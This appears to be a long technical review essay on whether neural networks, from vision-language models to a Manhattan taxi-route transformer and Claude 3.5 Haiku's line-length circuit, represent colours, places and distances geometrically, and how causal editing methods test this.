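A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. One part of it turns the picture into a series of hidden states, which a language model then processes together with the words of the question. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* describes colour swaps in three such models, using 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours. The researchers tried to change each colour to each of the other five, which made 300 edits per model for each method. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are directions of length 1 for the old and new colours, every hidden state $h$ from the picture becomes

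$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B.$$

This edit replaces however much of the old colour is present in the representation with the same amount of the new one, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength.

The researchers found the directions in three ways. They trained probes, they tidied the probes' directions by keeping only the part that fitted a regular pattern of colours and shapes, and they averaged the hidden states from simple drawings in each colour. These are the percentages of edits after which the model named the new colour:

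| Source of the directions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 |
| Tidied probe | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 |
| Average | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

The plain probe directions barely worked in two of the models, which is consistent with the general problem that the direction that best predicts a property may not be the one later layers use. The averages worked well in all three models. They came from drawings with one exact shade per colour, yet they worked on photographs with natural lighting. Damage to the model is unlikely to explain these results, because it wouldn't make the model name the chosen colour so often.

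All of these edits swap one colour label for another. The same study also mapped 100 hues, but only to see how the model had arranged them. Another of its tasks comes closer to testing distances. The models had to pick which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most like a target colour. Distance round the colour wheel and similarity between hidden states predicted the chosen square about equally well (67 to 75 per cent of the time), but the hidden states predicted the models' confidence much better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the colour wheel. This suggests that a model's own arrangement of colours affects its judgements of similarity, but the evidence is only correlational. Editing the hidden states during this task would be a much better test.

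Other label swaps have had mixed success. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), which used pictures of words in coloured lettering, edits to the colour alone worked in 37 to 41 per cent of cases, perhaps partly because the directions for the words were about twice as long as those for the colours. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), researchers replaced the hidden states for a patch of pure colour with the vector that the model, Chameleon, uses to score a different colour word as its next output. They counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the picture's other, unedited colour, which is a sensible check for general damage. But because the vector already favours the new colour word, the model could succeed by copying it to the answer, without treating anything as a colour.

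An edit can also fail because it is applied to the wrong part of the image. In *LOCUS*, Huang (2026) studied Janus-Pro, which generates an image as 576 tokens, row by row from the top. A probe identified the object's colour from ten options with 67 per cent accuracy. Adding a colour direction to the earliest tokens overrode a conflicting prompt, such as a request for a blue car, in only 27 per cent of trials, about as often as adding a random direction. Adding it to all the tokens worked almost every time. When Huang patched in hidden states from a run with a different colour, those for the part of the image containing the object were the most effective.

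### A "red" vector from a text model

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a direction for "red" from Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model, and used it in PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model built on Gemma. They gave PaliGemma a yellow-orange image and added the direction to the image's hidden states at layer 20, at increasing strengths. The most probable colour was yellow-orange at first. The probability of "orange" peaked at a strength of 50, and "red" became the most probable colour above 75. With other images and directions, the most probable colour changed from green through teal to blue, from red through purple to blue, and from purple through pink to red.

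The colours in the middle are the interesting part, because nobody added a direction for orange or teal. If the model's colours were unrelated labels, we would expect yellow to give way directly to red. A toy calculation shows what the middle step requires. Suppose the model scores each colour word by multiplying the hidden state with a vector for that word. Let the vectors for yellow and red, $y$ and $r$, have length 1 and be at right angles, and let orange be halfway between them, at $(y + r)/\sqrt{2}$. The image starts at $y$ and the edit adds $\alpha r$, so the scores are

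$$\text{yellow: } 1, \qquad \text{orange: } \frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{red: } \alpha.$$

Orange has the highest score when $\alpha$ is between about 0.41 and 2.41. If orange were unrelated to the other two, its score would stay at zero and it would never appear.

If orange is instead closer to yellow, at $(2y + r)/\sqrt{5}$, it has the highest score at strengths between 0.24 and 1.62, but the sequence of answers is still yellow, orange, red. So the sequence is some evidence that orange lies between yellow and red for the model, but almost no evidence of how far it is from either. The strengths at which the answer changes do depend on these distances, but we don't know how many degrees of hue a strength of 50 corresponds to. The experiment is therefore more informative than a label swap, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift in hue.

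Even the evidence for order is weaker than it looks. The image's colour, #FFB400, has a hue of about 42 degrees, while the standard web colour "orange" is at 39 and yellow is at 60. "Orange" was probably a close second from the start, so any push that weakened the first answer might have produced it. The changes from green to blue and from red to blue have a different problem. People often describe teal as blue-green and purple as a mixture of red and blue, so word associations alone could place these words between their neighbours.

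Shifting a model's representation of yellow towards blue would be more revealing than the published examples. The midpoint between pure screen yellow and pure screen blue in CIELAB is a dull mauve, which word associations would be unlikely to produce. An answer of "green" would be ambiguous, because people say yellow and blue paint make green, and green also lies between them on the colour wheel.

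### Setting colour by formula in an image generator

The best example of a measured shift comes from FLUX, an image generator made by Black Forest Labs. FLUX works on latents, the shorter lists of numbers that an encoder produces when it compresses images. To make an image, FLUX starts with random latents and refines them in 50 steps, then a decoder turns them into pixels.

Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, encoded 400 images, each a single colour, and averaged the latents within each image. Three directions accounted for all the variation. One ran from dark to light, and the hues formed a circle in the plane of the other two, with greys in the middle and vivid colours round the edge. The shape was roughly two cones joined at their bases, with black at one tip and white at the other. This closely matches HSL, a common way of describing colours by hue, saturation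 and lightness.

To convert a position $c$ into a colour, they encoded black ($b$), white ($w$) and six hues as reference points. Lightness is how far along the line from black to white the position lies:

$$l = \frac{(c-b)\cdot(w-b)}{\|w-b\|^2}.$$

Hue is the angle round this line. If the position is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way round from one reference hue, $\theta_k$, to the next, then

$$h = \theta_k + \alpha(\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k).$$

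A position a quarter of the way from red (0°) to yellow (60°) therefore has a hue of 15°. Saturation is the distance $d$ from the black–white line, divided by the greatest distance possible at that lightness:

$$s = \frac{d}{R\,(1 - |2l - 1|)},$$

where $R$ is the radius at the widest point. The same formulas work in reverse, so they give a position for any colour a researcher might choose.

Pach and colleagues applied their edit at step 9, shifting the latents so that their average matched the target colour. They also had to rescale the positions, because all colours start near grey and move outwards as FLUX refines the image. They tested 51 target colours and measured the errors in degrees of hue and with CIEDE2000, a refined version of CIELAB distance.

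| How they set the colour | Hue error, plain images | CIEDE2000, plain images | Hue error, objects | CIEDE2000, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 88° | 39 | 86° | 42 |
| Naming it in the prompt | 24° | 20 | 30° | 23 |
| Editing the whole image | 8° | 11 | 18° | 16 |
| Editing only the object | – | – | 14° | 14 |

Choosing hues at random would give an average error of 90°, so 8° is very accurate. Saturation was harder to control, with average errors between 22 and 37 per cent. On a standard test that checks only for the right basic colour, editing the whole image raised the success rate from 9 to 72 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when the prompt named the colour.

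Colour is much easier to edit here than in a language model. Engineers trained the decoder to rebuild images from their latents, and training penalised differences between the rebuilt image and the original. The latents therefore had to carry colour accurately, and the decoder had to turn them into the right colours. This means we know in advance that the decoder uses the latents as colour. A language model outputs words and has no component built to turn its representations into colours.

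The formulas alone therefore show little about whether FLUX's own network, which refines the latents, uses the colour representation as colour. The crystal ball example is more informative. When Pach and colleagues recoloured the ball partway through generation, its reflection on the table and the smoke around it changed colour too. If the edit didn't directly cover those areas, FLUX must have used the ball's new colour in generating the rest of the scene. Edits at the last step, after which the network could not adjust the image, left the colour looking like a thin layer on the surface.

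### Deleting hue from a small network

In a simple enough network, researchers can predict how much damage an edit will do for each colour. *Experiment 2.7* is a notebook from the project behind *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025). Its network takes in a colour as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, compresses it to four numbers, and rebuilds the colour from them. Training encouraged the network to put pure red at (1, 0, 0, 0) and other vivid colours in the plane of the first two numbers. The experimenter predicted that deleting those two numbers would cause large errors for vivid colours and small ones for greys, then set all the weights into and out of them to zero.

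Without hue, the network can only produce greys, so we can also calculate how large its errors should be. The grey with the smallest squared error sets red, green and blue to the average of the colour's three amounts. The average squared error is then 0.22 for red, (1, 0, 0), and yellow, (1, 1, 0), 0.17 for orange, (1, 0.5, 0), and zero for any grey. For paler or darker colours, the error shrinks with the square of the product of saturation and brightness. If the network always produces the best grey, half the colours on an evenly spaced grid of hues, saturations and brightnesses should have an error below about 0.0065.

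The results fit the calculation well. Vivid colours all came out grey, while greys hardly changed. The median error rose from 0.000015 to 0.008, and the errors were largest for the primary colours (red, green and blue) and the secondary ones (yellow, cyan and magenta), as predicted. The largest error was 0.31, above the calculated 0.22, because the network didn't output the best greys. It turned primary colours nearly black and secondary ones nearly white, and pure black for red would give an error of 0.33.

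The mistakes are the ones that losing hue should cause, which is a much more specific result than a general drop in accuracy. But the network's only task was to reproduce colours, and its training had put hue in the first two numbers, so there was little doubt that it would use them. The experiment also removes hue rather than shifting it by a measured amount. A test of such a shift could rotate the first two numbers by, say, 20 degrees and check whether the hues of the output colours turned by a matching amount.

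## A navigation model whose use of its map has been traced

The most complete account of how a model uses a map comes from a network that gives taxi directions in Manhattan. Its layers have attention and MLP steps, like a language model's, but its vocabulary consists of intersections and compass directions. That vocabulary makes it much easier to study than a language model, because the researchers know where the taxi is after every move and which moves the streets allow there.

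### The taxi routes and the tangled map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street connections. Each ride consists of a starting intersection, a destination, a series of moves such as N or SW, and an end marker. They trained models to predict the next item in these rides without showing them any coordinates. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying conditions, and a third from 91 million random walks.

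The models did very well on the usual tests. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes between new pairs of intersections were valid, and the first model nearly always found the shortest one. A linear probe could also recover the taxi's current intersection from the hidden states.

However, a model can predict legal moves well without representing anything. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

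They therefore devised two stricter tests, called compression and distinction. Compression requires the model to allow the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, if the destination is also the same. Distinction requires it to allow different continuations after routes that lead to different places. For distinction, precision is the share of the differences in the model's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces.

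| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

Even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers drew the street map implied by its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. The map was much more accurate when they drew it from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's own error rate. When the researchers forced detours by replacing three-quarters of the model's moves with the legal moves it ranked lowest, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid. Replacing a tenth of the shortest-route model's moves in the same way left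 only 6 per cent of its routes valid.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. Their tests can't distinguish a bad map from a good map used badly, because a driver with a perfect map who has lost track of the car's position will also make impossible turns.

### Moving the taxi inside the model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas reached the opposite conclusion about the random-walk model. They averaged its hidden states over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. They call the resulting direction for each intersection an intersection feature. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the average nearest to the model's hidden state at layer 18 correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time.

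To test whether the model uses these features, they chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at X, they subtracted X's feature from the hidden state at layer 11 and added T's, each at 1.5 times its normal strength:

$$\tilde h = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

The edit counted as a success if the model's next move was the one that leads from T to the destination. The edit succeeded at least once for 99.3 per cent of the 4,202 testable intersections.

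That criterion is lenient, because an intersection needed only one success and had about six trials on average. In a smaller comparison, adding the features of random intersections succeeded in 8 per cent of trials, and at that rate roughly four in ten intersections would pass by luck. 94.0 per cent of intersections succeeded in more than half their trials, which is a better figure because luck can't explain it. In the smaller comparison, the edit worked in 93 per cent of trials, while directions taken from a probe worked in at most 59 per cent. This is another case in which the direction a probe finds is not the best one to edit.

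When the researchers add a place, the model answers with a move that is right only from that place. This edit therefore can't succeed just by making the model repeat an added word, as many edits to large language models can. But the model could still succeed with only a list of intersections and the streets that join them, which, like a subway diagram, needn't represent distances correctly.

Beckmann and colleagues also looked for individual streets in the model. They added an intersection's feature to an otherwise average state, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. Probes trained to predict the next intersection were right 89.2 per cent of the time, even for starting intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03 per cent for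 probes trained on shuffled targets.

The probes and the edit can give conflicting results. In a smaller version of the model, the probes improved steadily during training, while the top-five score for the edit rose to 59 per cent and then fell to 32 per cent. The researchers suspect that the edit becomes less suitable as the model relies more on a history of positions, which the edit doesn't supply. That is plausible, but it leaves probes, with their usual limits, as the best evidence for streets in the smaller model.

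The model does rely on such a history, keeping a running estimate of the taxi's position and updating it with each move. When the researchers removed the position information from earlier hidden states on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Restoring only the last six positions brought accuracy back to 91.7 per cent.

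### A compass with a measurable error

Knowing which moves are legal doesn't get a taxi to its destination. The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a part of the hidden state that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. To find it, they sorted hidden states into 16 groups by this direction, after removing differences between intersections. If $\theta_b$ is the direction for group $b$ and $\mu_b$ is the group's average state, measured from the overall average, two sums give the compass's axes:

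$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b.$$

A state's position along the two axes then gives an angle. On new rides, this angle differed from the true direction of the destination by a median of 18.1 degrees.

The researchers then set the compass to 16 chosen directions in turn and let the model drive for up to 12 legal moves. The taxi's overall direction of travel differed from the chosen one by a median of 18.1 degrees, the same as the previous figure, apparently by coincidence. A random direction would be off by 90 degrees on average. The street grid accounts for little of the error, because the best possible 12-move routes were off by a median of only 1.0 degree.

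The researchers chose an angle, and the model's behaviour changed by about the expected angle, which a plain list of destinations couldn't produce. The work on colour in text-only models lacks this kind of measured shift.

With the compass removed, at least 99.5 per cent of the model's moves were still legal, but it seldom reached distant destinations. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, its success rate fell from 94 to 23 per cent, while removing a random plane left the rate at 94 per cent. For those three to six moves away, removing the compass lowered the rate only from 100 to 68 per cent, presumably because a wandering taxi often passes nearby places anyway.

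This part of the state could mean "go north" rather than "the destination is to the north", since the steering result fits both descriptions. The difference hardly matters for explaining the routes. A preference for going north gets the taxi to its destination only if the preference depends on where the destination is, and the removal experiment shows that the model needs this preference for long trips.

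### Coordinates that nobody has shown the model to use

The intersection features also contain a very accurate map. At layer 6, a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988 for each. This is the study's strongest probe result, but Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses this map. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from the compass, which is much harder to read accurately.

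The model might calculate the compass angle from the coordinates that the probe finds, since the direction from one place to another depends on the differences between their coordinates. It probably doesn't store a separate direction for each ordered pair of intersections, because there are about 21 million of them. But its typical error is 18 degrees, so it could be using something much cruder than coordinates, such as the directions between neighbourhoods. To find out, researchers would have to shift an intersection's encoded coordinates and see whether the compass angle changed to match. Beckmann and colleagues report no such edit.

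The same probe scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. That copy has learned nothing about Manhattan, so these scores need another explanation.

The averaging probably explains this. Rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share starting points and destinations. Even random weights turn similar inputs into similar hidden states, so the averages for these intersections are similar too. The probe can then learn from its training labels which location goes with each kind of average. If this is right, much of the map in the untrained network comes from the routes and how the researchers processed them.

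Training raises the score substantially, from about 0.5 to 0.988, but the effective baseline for such a map is about 0.5, not zero. The improvement could also be a by-product of learning which streets connect.

### Intersections that offer the same moves

Distances between intersection features match distances on the map only loosely, and depend more on which moves are legal at each intersection. Two intersections that both allow only N and E tend to have similar features even when they are far apart, while neighbouring intersections with different exits may have quite different ones. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing, an affordance being something that a situation allows one to do.

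The intersections fall into 104 groups, each with its own set of legal moves. For 91 per cent of intersections, the feature was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers included each feature in its own group's average, so an intersection with a unique set of moves is compared with itself and always matches. In a fairer comparison, a program sorted the features into clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these clusters scored 0.57 against the groups based on legal moves and 0.19 against clusters based on location.

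Location still has some effect. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the closest pairs on the map had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 and the most distant pairs 0.21. (The cosine is 1 for features that point the same way and 0 for features at right angles.)

Legal moves affect the features more, so distances between features would probably correlate only weakly with distances on the map, even though the coordinate probe scores 0.988. Neither result would reveal the compass, the spatial information that researchers have shown the model uses.

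Training probably explains the packing, because it penalises illegal predictions at every step, whereas geographical distance helps only indirectly, by indicating which way to go. The smaller version of the model also seems to have learned which moves were legal at an intersection before it learned which intersection it was at. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the features gave the complete set of legal moves for 87 per cent of intersections, but only 9 per cent of intersections were reliably decodable.

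If language models follow the same pattern, they may represent two colour words similarly mainly when similar words can follow both, and only secondarily when the colours look alike. A modest match with CIELAB would then be unsurprising.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, see this kind of grouping as a shortcoming. They gave trained models small new tasks and examined how the models generalised. One test used a transformer trained on the moves of an agent on a line of up to five positions. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the transformer on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences ending at the same position. A model that represents positions should do this easily, but the transformer often didn't. The models also tended to treat different positions alike when the same moves were legal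 at both.

A model predicted the paths of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers fitted a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

These results show that a model can predict well even when its knowledge isn't in a form that transfers to new tasks. They don't show what the original model uses for its original task, because the new training changes the weights. The taxi model groups intersections by legal moves but still distinguishes nearly all of them, so the grouping is compatible with a detailed map. These edits don't show whether the map would help the taxi model learn a new task, such as estimating the distance between two intersections.

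### Why the taxi makes impossible turns

The map is good, so something else must cause the model's mistakes. The model has features for 4,516 intersections, but 90 per cent of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, a cosine of about 0.67, so when one feature is active, its nearest neighbour is partly active too.

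This overlap is harmless while the signal for the true position is strong. Suppose the signal has strength $w$ and a wrong intersection's feature has cosine $c$ with the true one. The true intersection reads as $w$ and the wrong one as $cw$, so it takes a disturbance of

$$(1-c)\,w$$

in the wrong one's favour to put it ahead. At the strength to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weakened signals, 509 in their units, and with $c = 0.67$, that is about 168. If the signal drops to 244, a typical value in one kind of failure, it is only about 81.

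The signal drops in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, but the pairs that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. On these longer rides, the taxi is sometimes still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 or more moves. Such states made up only 0.1 per cent of training states but 5.4 per cent of the states in the longer rides, and 57 per cent of the illegal moves occurred in them. The model's mistakes are therefore concentrated in certain situations, unlike the random mistakes that Vafa and colleagues added to correct routes for comparison.

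When the model mistakes one intersection for another, the error is mostly harmless, because the wrong intersection usually allows the same moves as the right one, and the model then uses the history of positions to correct its estimate. Affordance packing therefore protects the model from some of the confusion that superposition causes.

The compression test measures something similar. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the hidden states at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the routes stayed the same and only the destination was moved further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

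### A wrong position with the matching mistakes

On Harding's account, a state misrepresents something if correcting it removes the mistake. The taxi model allows a direct test of this. In about a quarter of the illegal moves on long rides, the most active intersection was a wrong one fairly similar to the true one. In these cases, removing the wrong intersection's activity cut the probability of an illegal move by 55 per cent, and strengthening the true position cut it by 56 per cent. Removing the activity for every position except the true one cut it by 80 per cent.

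The researchers also created such mistakes by taking 400 states in which the model had the right position and pushing them towards a wrong intersection. A push in a random direction made 12 per cent of the next moves illegal, while a push towards a wrong intersection, at the strongest setting, made 48 per cent illegal. All of the moves in this second group of illegal moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. We'd expect this from a false belief about the taxi's position, and it is hard to explain as general damage.

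In another 29 per cent of the illegal moves, the signal for the real intersection was so weak that the most active intersection had almost nothing in common with the real one. Removing that intersection's activity eliminated only 34 per cent of the illegal probability. In these cases, the model's state seems too garbled to represent any particular wrong place.

When the researchers reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so some of the detour failures must have other causes.

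Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model meets the demands of structural accounts of representation, because its states mirror the streets and it exploits those states. The evidence supports this well for the street network. The teleportation edit shows that the model uses positions as positions, and the compass edit shows that it uses directions as directions. Neither edit shows that the model uses the geographical distances among intersections, which the coordinate probe recovers well.

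### Training routes and the Othello models

Training data made a large difference to how many intersections could be decoded. In the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13 and 17 per cent of them. Yet both models had a compass, and steering it worked nearly as well, with median errors of 26 and 23 degrees. A model can evidently use direction without representing individual places clearly.

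Models trained on the board game Othello support the same conclusion. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one model on championship games and another on artificial games, and both passed the usual tests of legal moves and probe accuracy. When Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests, the artificial-game model did well. The championship model mostly failed to treat different openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and its play broke down when they forced it to make unusual moves. Championship players avoid most legal moves, just as shortest routes avoid most streets, so large parts of the game and the map are missing from the training data.

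The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model trained on the same random taxi rides to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next move, and reports a compression score of 0.71 and a more consistent street map. Beckmann and colleagues found that this model lost track of its position in 0.24 per cent of steps on long rides, compared with 1.52 per cent for the original model. The original's position features were about as good, so the new model probably did better because it used its map more reliably.

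### How a language model measures the space left on a line

A taxi model handles only routes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparable case in a general language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The distance it studies is the number of characters left before the end of a line. In text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to predict the line breaks, although its input doesn't specify the line width or the number of characters in each token.

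In the main example, lines are up to 50 characters wide, the current one has 42 characters, and the next word would be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, this needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit and the model should break the line. Gurnee and colleagues found these steps:

1. Attention heads (separate units within the attention step) in the first layers add up token lengths to estimate how many characters the current line has.
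2. A similar process estimates the width of earlier lines and stores it at their line breaks.
3. Other heads compare the two estimates to work out how much space is left.
4. Later layers combine this with the length of the word that the model is about to write, and favour a line break if the word is too long.

The comparison in step 3 depends on the geometry. The character counts lie along a curve in the hidden states, and so do the line widths. Each head effectively rotates one curve relative to the other. As a simplified example, put every count on a circle, with two degrees per character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If a head rotates counts by 16 degrees, the two line up, and the head responds most strongly. In general, its response is

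$$\cos\big(2(w - c) - 16\big),$$

where $w$ is the width, $c$ is the count and the angle is in degrees. This depends only on the difference $w - c$, so the same head can detect that eight characters are left on a line of any width. One head gives an ambiguous answer (one of the real heads responds similarly to 5 and 17 characters left), but several heads with different rotations together give a precise one.

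The researchers tested this account by editing the model's internal states. Removing the six dimensions that contain most of the information about the character count seriously harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for 42 characters with the averages for other counts changed whether the model predicted a break, and so did changing the estimate of the remaining space.

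The researchers could also disrupt the model's line-break predictions without editing its hidden states. In files that record changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. Inserting them into the ordinary passage drew some of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. The model apparently got the line's length wrong because these heads measure it from the previous line break. Most of the 180 pairs of characters the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

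This is the clearest evidence that a general language model can use a distance as a distance. The later layers compare two positions and use the difference, like the comparer in the example with three colours. But the same mechanism may not exist for distances between cities, because the model can work out a line's length from its tokens, while the distance from Oslo to Rome depends on what it has learned about the two cities.

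Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, give some reason for doubt. They looked in three smaller models for similar curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found such curves when the model could work out the quantity directly from individual tokens. When it had to combine information from several places or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Colours and cities also require the model to combine or extract information in this way.

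### How far tracing can go

Both studies had advantages that work on colours and cities lacks. The taxi researchers had the true street map and knew the taxi's position at every step. Gurnee and colleagues could produce unlimited text with lines of any width. Even so, their first attempts with probes and patching failed, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model doesn't represent the count along a straight line, and the probe didn't show how the model used it.

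The researchers succeeded only after breaking the hidden states into simpler features, and they warn that the geometric analysis takes people a lot of time. Their account also has gaps, even though very small language models can do the task. For example, they don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles uncertainty about its count.

The laboratories that did most to develop such methods have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside models, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating unwanted behaviour, and on broader descriptions of what models do internally. The team changed partly because a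 complete account has proved difficult, but much of the reason is that the work has become more urgent, since newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report a similar change at Google DeepMind. So we shouldn't expect either laboratory to trace how a large model represents the whole map of the world any time soon, though tracing a single well-chosen task may still be feasible.

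One technical obstacle is superposition, in which features share too few dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that the weights can then strongly connect features that never occur together in real text. A researcher who found a strong connection between "Oslo" and "north" in the weights couldn't assume that the model ever used it. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a one-layer model.

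In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that neurons are active in few situations and that short descriptions can predict their behaviour. Cammarata mainly disputes that networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily. The taxi model's features overlap heavily but not arbitrarily, since intersections with the same legal moves lie together.

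If Cammarata is right, finding the neurons that respond to a colour or a region could become routine, but researchers would still have to find out how later layers use them. In the line-length study, dozens of features seemed related to line breaks, and Gurnee and colleagues could tell them apart only after testing them on text whose line widths they had set.

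## How a decisive test could be designed

No study seems to have shown that a language model treats colours or cities as points at measured distances from one another, but most of the methods for testing this already exist. The test proposed below combines them, and nobody has reported running it.

### Swapping one variable between two runs

The test starts from causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a simple program describes what a neural network does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out its general theory. Suppose a model is asked whether Lyon is nearer to Paris (about 390 km away) or Milan (about 340 km). A researcher might guess that the model retrieves a position for each city, works out the two distances and outputs the nearer city, in this case Milan.

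To test the guess, the researcher also runs the model on the same question about Nantes, then copies only the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the city's position into the run about Lyon. This swap is called an interchange edit. In the simple program, the same swap changes the answer to Paris, because Nantes is much nearer to Paris than to Milan. If the guess is right, the model's answer should also change to Paris, while its answers about Lyon's population should stay the same.

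The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \big[\,\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{program}(b \leftarrow s)\,\big].$$

Here $b$ is the input being edited, $s$ is the input that supplies the new value, $N$ is the number of swaps, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A network can answer every question correctly and still score below 100 per cent. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers correctly on all four of its possible inputs. With two variables to swap and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 possible swaps. Six give the wrong result, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

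The researcher also has to find the part of the hidden state that holds the variable, which is rarely just a few individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) does this by training a rotation of the hidden state so that a few of the rotated coordinates hold the variable. The rotation is trained so that swapping those coordinates makes the model give the program's answers as often as possible.

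### When the mapping does the work

This search has a similar weakness to a flexible probe, because it fits the mapping to the same kind of answers that are meant to test the hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, not just a rotation, almost any program fits almost any network that does the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that hidden states keep all information about the input and that every possible answer can be reached from every layer. Roughly, such a mapping can identify both inputs from the hidden states, then supply whatever state makes the network give the program's answer.

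They also found such mappings in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. A flexible mapping reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They grant that the network implements the program in a minimal sense but deny that this explains much. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to. One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this view. The flexible mapping scored poorly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in the fitting.

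Some positive evidence also supports this reply. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used variables that researchers had already located inside models to predict whether the models would respond correctly to unfamiliar inputs. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a price lies between two others and is then given the same question in Turkish lira.

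Allowing only linear mappings would be a simpler reply, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because a linear mapping can still combine a direction that the task doesn't use with one that changes the output, as in the earlier example of unused latitude. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such pairings in real models and called them parasite features. They made Pythia-1B appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, although no competent model of English does this.

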